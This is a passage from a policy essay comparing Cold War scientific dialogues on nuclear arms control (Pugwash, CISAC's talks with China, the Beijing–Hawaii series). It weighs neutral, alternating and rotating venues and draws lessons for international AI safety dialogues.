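Soviet members attended Pugwash meetings only with their leaders' permission, and sometimes at their leaders' request. Vladimir Pavlichenko, a translator who worked for the KGB, was constantly with them and influenced what they could say. He also went with them to meetings abroad, and Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* identifies him in a photograph from the second conference, in Quebec in 1958. Soviet scientists could still talk more openly on walks with trusted Western colleagues, in Moscow as well as in Canada.

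The Western members didn't want to appear controlled by Eaton, a rich American, but they made the problem worse when they tried to get rid of him. His assistant, Betty Royon, had run the conference office, and in June 1960 the committee agreed that Pavlichenko, a KGB man, should replace her for the Moscow conference.

The historians also warn against treating the Western side as entirely private. Kraft and colleagues cite research linking American scientific exchanges of the period to intelligence gathering. They consider the influence of Pugwash difficult to assess, partly because many records remain secret. Matthew Evangelista, who worked in Soviet archives, credits Pugwash with helping to prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles of 1987. Nobody seems to have traced a comparable result to the Moscow conference alone. The conference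 may have helped Pugwash more than arms control, since scientists who had attended now worked in the White House. Over the following years, officials stopped regarding the Pugwash meetings as unreliable and began using them to try out ideas.

### Panofsky goes to Beijing

The US National Academy of Sciences wanted such a channel without the publicity, so in 1980 it set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to talk to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two groups appear to have taken turns hosting, mostly in Moscow and Washington. Unlike IDAIS, they agreed to issue no joint statements or public reports. CISAC got most of its money from private foundations but kept the American government fully informed.

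Its chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, wanted similar talks with China, which had not yet joined any international nuclear arms control agreement. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) uses Panofsky's diary and Chinese memoirs to describe how he got them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences at first replied that, as a civilian body, it was the wrong partner. But Panofsky was also the official adviser on a particle accelerator that China was building in Beijing, so he had a reason to visit and a good reputation there.

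On 23 May 1988, Panofsky met about 30 people at the accelerator institute, accompanied only by an American student who took notes. The group included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Cheng Kaijia, a leading figure in its nuclear tests. A few days earlier, Panofsky had called the guest list "somewhat frightening" because so many of the people on it worked on weapons. China seems very unlikely to have sent that group to Geneva to hear one American professor.

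The Chinese scientists were willing to discuss a wide range of subjects:

- deep cuts in American and Soviet arsenals, and when China might join them
- limits on nuclear tests, including a quota for each country
- weapons in space and missile defence
- whether Japan or Taiwan might build a bomb
- China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first

One speaker said China needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable. But while Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine, no Chinese participant directly questioned Chinese policy.

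Zhu Guangya, whose approval mattered most, did not attend the formal meeting. He had organised the Chinese bomb project and still helped run the weapons programme. The Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee, a friend of both men, arranged a lunch for the next day, and Zhu promised to do his best to set up a Chinese counterpart to CISAC. Lee's invitation to lunch in the same city may have achieved more than the formal meeting.

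In October 1988 CISAC sent a delegation to Beijing for two days. This time six Chinese specialists and an interpreter took part. Hu Side, a weapons scientist, explained why he saw little point in banning only tests above ten kilotons. The first stage of a hydrogen bomb, the hardest part to design, usually explodes with less force than that, so designers could keep testing it. The Americans could follow this at once, and they learned why China held its position. In private conversations they also heard that China had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. But the Chinese weren't ready to discuss numbers, and the Americans had trouble turning prepared papers into a discussion.

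China's Central Military Commission had approved the talks. Years later Hu revealed that his group had reported to Zhu every evening, and that Zhu had suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. Meeting in Beijing made this supervision quick and easy. It also meant that the Americans were indirectly negotiating the dialogue's future with someone who could decide it. At the closing banquet, Zhu showed little interest in Panofsky's summary, presumably because he had already heard it all, and said the talks should continue.

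Zhu was more forthcoming in the United States. In October 1991 he led a Chinese delegation to Irvine, California, his first visit to the country since he left it as a student in 1950. He took an active part and, though he had spent his career making nuclear weapons, said that people had exaggerated their military importance. The location may have allowed him to be less formal. But by then China had set up its own arms control group with Zhu as chairman, so taking part was his job, whereas in 1988 the whole enterprise was still an experiment.

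### What broke off in 1999, and what didn't

The talks had already been delayed by two years because the National Academy suspended exchanges after the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. CISAC's next meetings had been due to take place in the United States in 1989 or 1990.

A second break came at the end of the 1990s. A congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets, and the authorities investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese American scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. CISAC's talks survived the disruption, but the controversy ended a related programme in which American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together to guard nuclear material. Wang dates the end to 1999, although the last exchanges were apparently in 1998. In 2017 China still wanted an American apology before it would resume wider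 cooperation, and Congress refused.

The distinction between supplying technology and exchanging arguments matters for AI safety. The American laboratories had supplied sensors, computers and software for a joint project with Chinese institutions, which made accusations of leakage easier to believe. CISAC, which had exchanged arguments, survived. In 2008, twenty years after their first meeting, CISAC and its Chinese counterpart published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, an unusual public product for such private talks.

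Panofsky believed the talks probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, and so to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had argued with him about this, also changed his mind, but said it was because of pollution, not Panofsky. Learning what a rival intends may also lead scientists to advise haste instead of restraint. From what it knew about arms control, Zhu's group expected a complete test ban, so it persuaded the government to speed up China's tests while they were still legal.

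### Beijing and Hawaii

The best comparison of two venues comes from a later track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear policy, in which American and Chinese experts met 11 times in Beijing and 11 times in Hawaii from 2004 to 2019. Brad Roberts, who attended most of the meetings, edited *Taking Stock* (2020), a review with contributions from both sides. Roberts writes that Beijing offered "direct access to interested stakeholders", while Hawaii was less formal and split the jet lag between the delegations.

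Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in the same collection that the Beijing meetings grew from 29 participants to more than 80. The Chinese side came to include diplomats, weapons scientists and officers of the force that operates China's nuclear missiles, who at first only listened from the back row. The hosts also arranged meetings with senior generals. The January 2013 participant list published by Pacific Forum (2013) includes Hu Side and the head of the defence ministry's bureau for North America. The Hawaii meetings had a larger share of academics, who spent more time on concepts and imagined crises.

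Yao and Roberts both attribute frankness to time and familiarity, and neither writes that people were franker in one place than the other. In the early years everyone spent a lot of time reciting official positions, including, Roberts admits, the Americans. Later much the same group met twice a year, and the conversation became easier.

Relations between the governments worsened after 2017. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting after Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department. The Hawaii meetings went ahead in 2018 and 2019, but Chinese participants had more trouble getting US visas, and officials harassed several of them at American airports, according to Yao. In early 2020 the Pentagon agency that had paid about $5 million over the years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting, ended its support. It complained that senior Chinese attendance was falling and that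 China still refused official nuclear talks. The Chinese participants thought the Americans were giving up a useful dialogue because it had not produced something better.

### One place, two places or many

None of these unofficial series stayed in one neutral place. The nearest example is the official test ban talks in Geneva, where governments sent scientists to settle the technical questions before diplomats tried to agree on a treaty. Panofsky, who led the American team on detecting explosions in space in 1959, found that whenever the experts disagreed, their technical judgements matched their governments' interests. Soviet scientists always thought monitoring would be easier than the Americans did.

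| | One neutral place | Alternating between rivals | Rotation with third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Geneva test ban talks | CISAC with China; Beijing and Hawaii | Pugwash |
| Access | Official delegations | Many of the host's officials and weapons experts | New people in each host country |
| Frankness | Experts kept to national positions | Grew as the same people kept meeting | Soviet minders travelled with their delegation |
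| Cost | Both sides travel every time | One side travels; visas can be difficult | A new organiser each time, though the host may pay |
| In a crisis | Talks outlasted the 1960 summit's collapse | Meetings cancelled in 1989 and 2018, then resumed or continued elsewhere | Moscow postponed twice; China left for decades |

Alternating meetings between the two countries gave the best access. The Americans met China's bomb designers in Beijing because the designers didn't have to travel, and the Chinese later got the same advantage in California. But alternating also lets each host stop the next meeting by doing nothing. The Hawaii series shows that this is less serious when the other side can still hold its own half of the meetings.

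Rotating locations helps a series of meetings reach people who are new to the subject. An international summer school on arms control went to Fudan University in Shanghai in 1992 partly to find younger Chinese scientists who might work on public questions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs*. But a large rotating conference has fewer repeat participants. Guest and colleagues see a general trade-off for AI dialogues between widening the network with newcomers and building stronger relationships through repeated meetings.

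A fixed neutral venue is the easiest to keep open, and Panofsky thought the ban on tests in space relied heavily on the Geneva talks. But American, British and Soviet negotiators finally agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow, in less than two weeks in July 1963. Historians credit the treaty to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had rethought the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Because the leaders wanted a treaty by then, negotiators could probably have finished it in Geneva too. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which moves among third countries, is a compromise between a fixed neutral venue and full rotation, but neither government has to host it.

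### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1988 the Chinese state employed nearly everyone who knew how to build a Chinese nuclear bomb, and could gather them in one room. Much of the equivalent knowledge about AI is held by companies. A meeting in Washington would bring scientists closer to American officials but not to the developers, most of whom work in California. Beijing is more like a capital in 1988, because several leading Chinese developers have their headquarters there and the government now decides whether some of their staff may travel. Western visitors therefore probably still gain more from meeting in Beijing than Chinese visitors do from meeting in Washington.

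Nuclear scientists also knew more clearly what they could not say. Governments classified weapons designs, and people like Hu had decades of practice explaining a policy without revealing the design behind it. An AI researcher has to guess which details of a safety test a competitor might find useful. The end of the laboratory programme suggests how much damage an accusation of leaking secrets could do.

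Nuclear weapons also changed slowly enough for scientists to build a dialogue over years. It took three years from Panofsky's first meeting to a permanent Chinese counterpart, and Michael May, a weapons designer on the American side, expected to need several meetings before anyone discussed specific numbers. If AI scientists wait three years for a proper partner, the systems they meant to discuss may be obsolete. That is a reason to meet wherever can host soon, with frequent video calls in between, rather than plan a carefully balanced sequence of cities.

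The nuclear scientists also agreed on more than AI researchers do. Everyone at the 1988 talks in Beijing knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, and they argued about how many each country should have. AI researchers still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system, and about what would count as a warning. In this respect, their discussions are more like the early Pugwash meetings than the later Beijing talks. In the mid-1950s, scientists were still arguing about how dangerous radioactive fallout was, while officials played it down, and exchanging data at Pugwash improved the scientists' understanding of it. When the danger itself is still in dispute, a visiting scientist may learn more from the other country's researchers and their evidence than from its generals.

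CISAC now uses the same format for cybersecurity, a subject closer to AI. The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* lists talks with Chinese military institutes on cyber security and crisis management, and an English–Chinese glossary of cybersecurity terms that is in progress. As with AI, companies hold much of the knowledge in this field, and it changes quickly. If the talks produce something useful, they will be a better guide for AI than what happened in Moscow in 1960.
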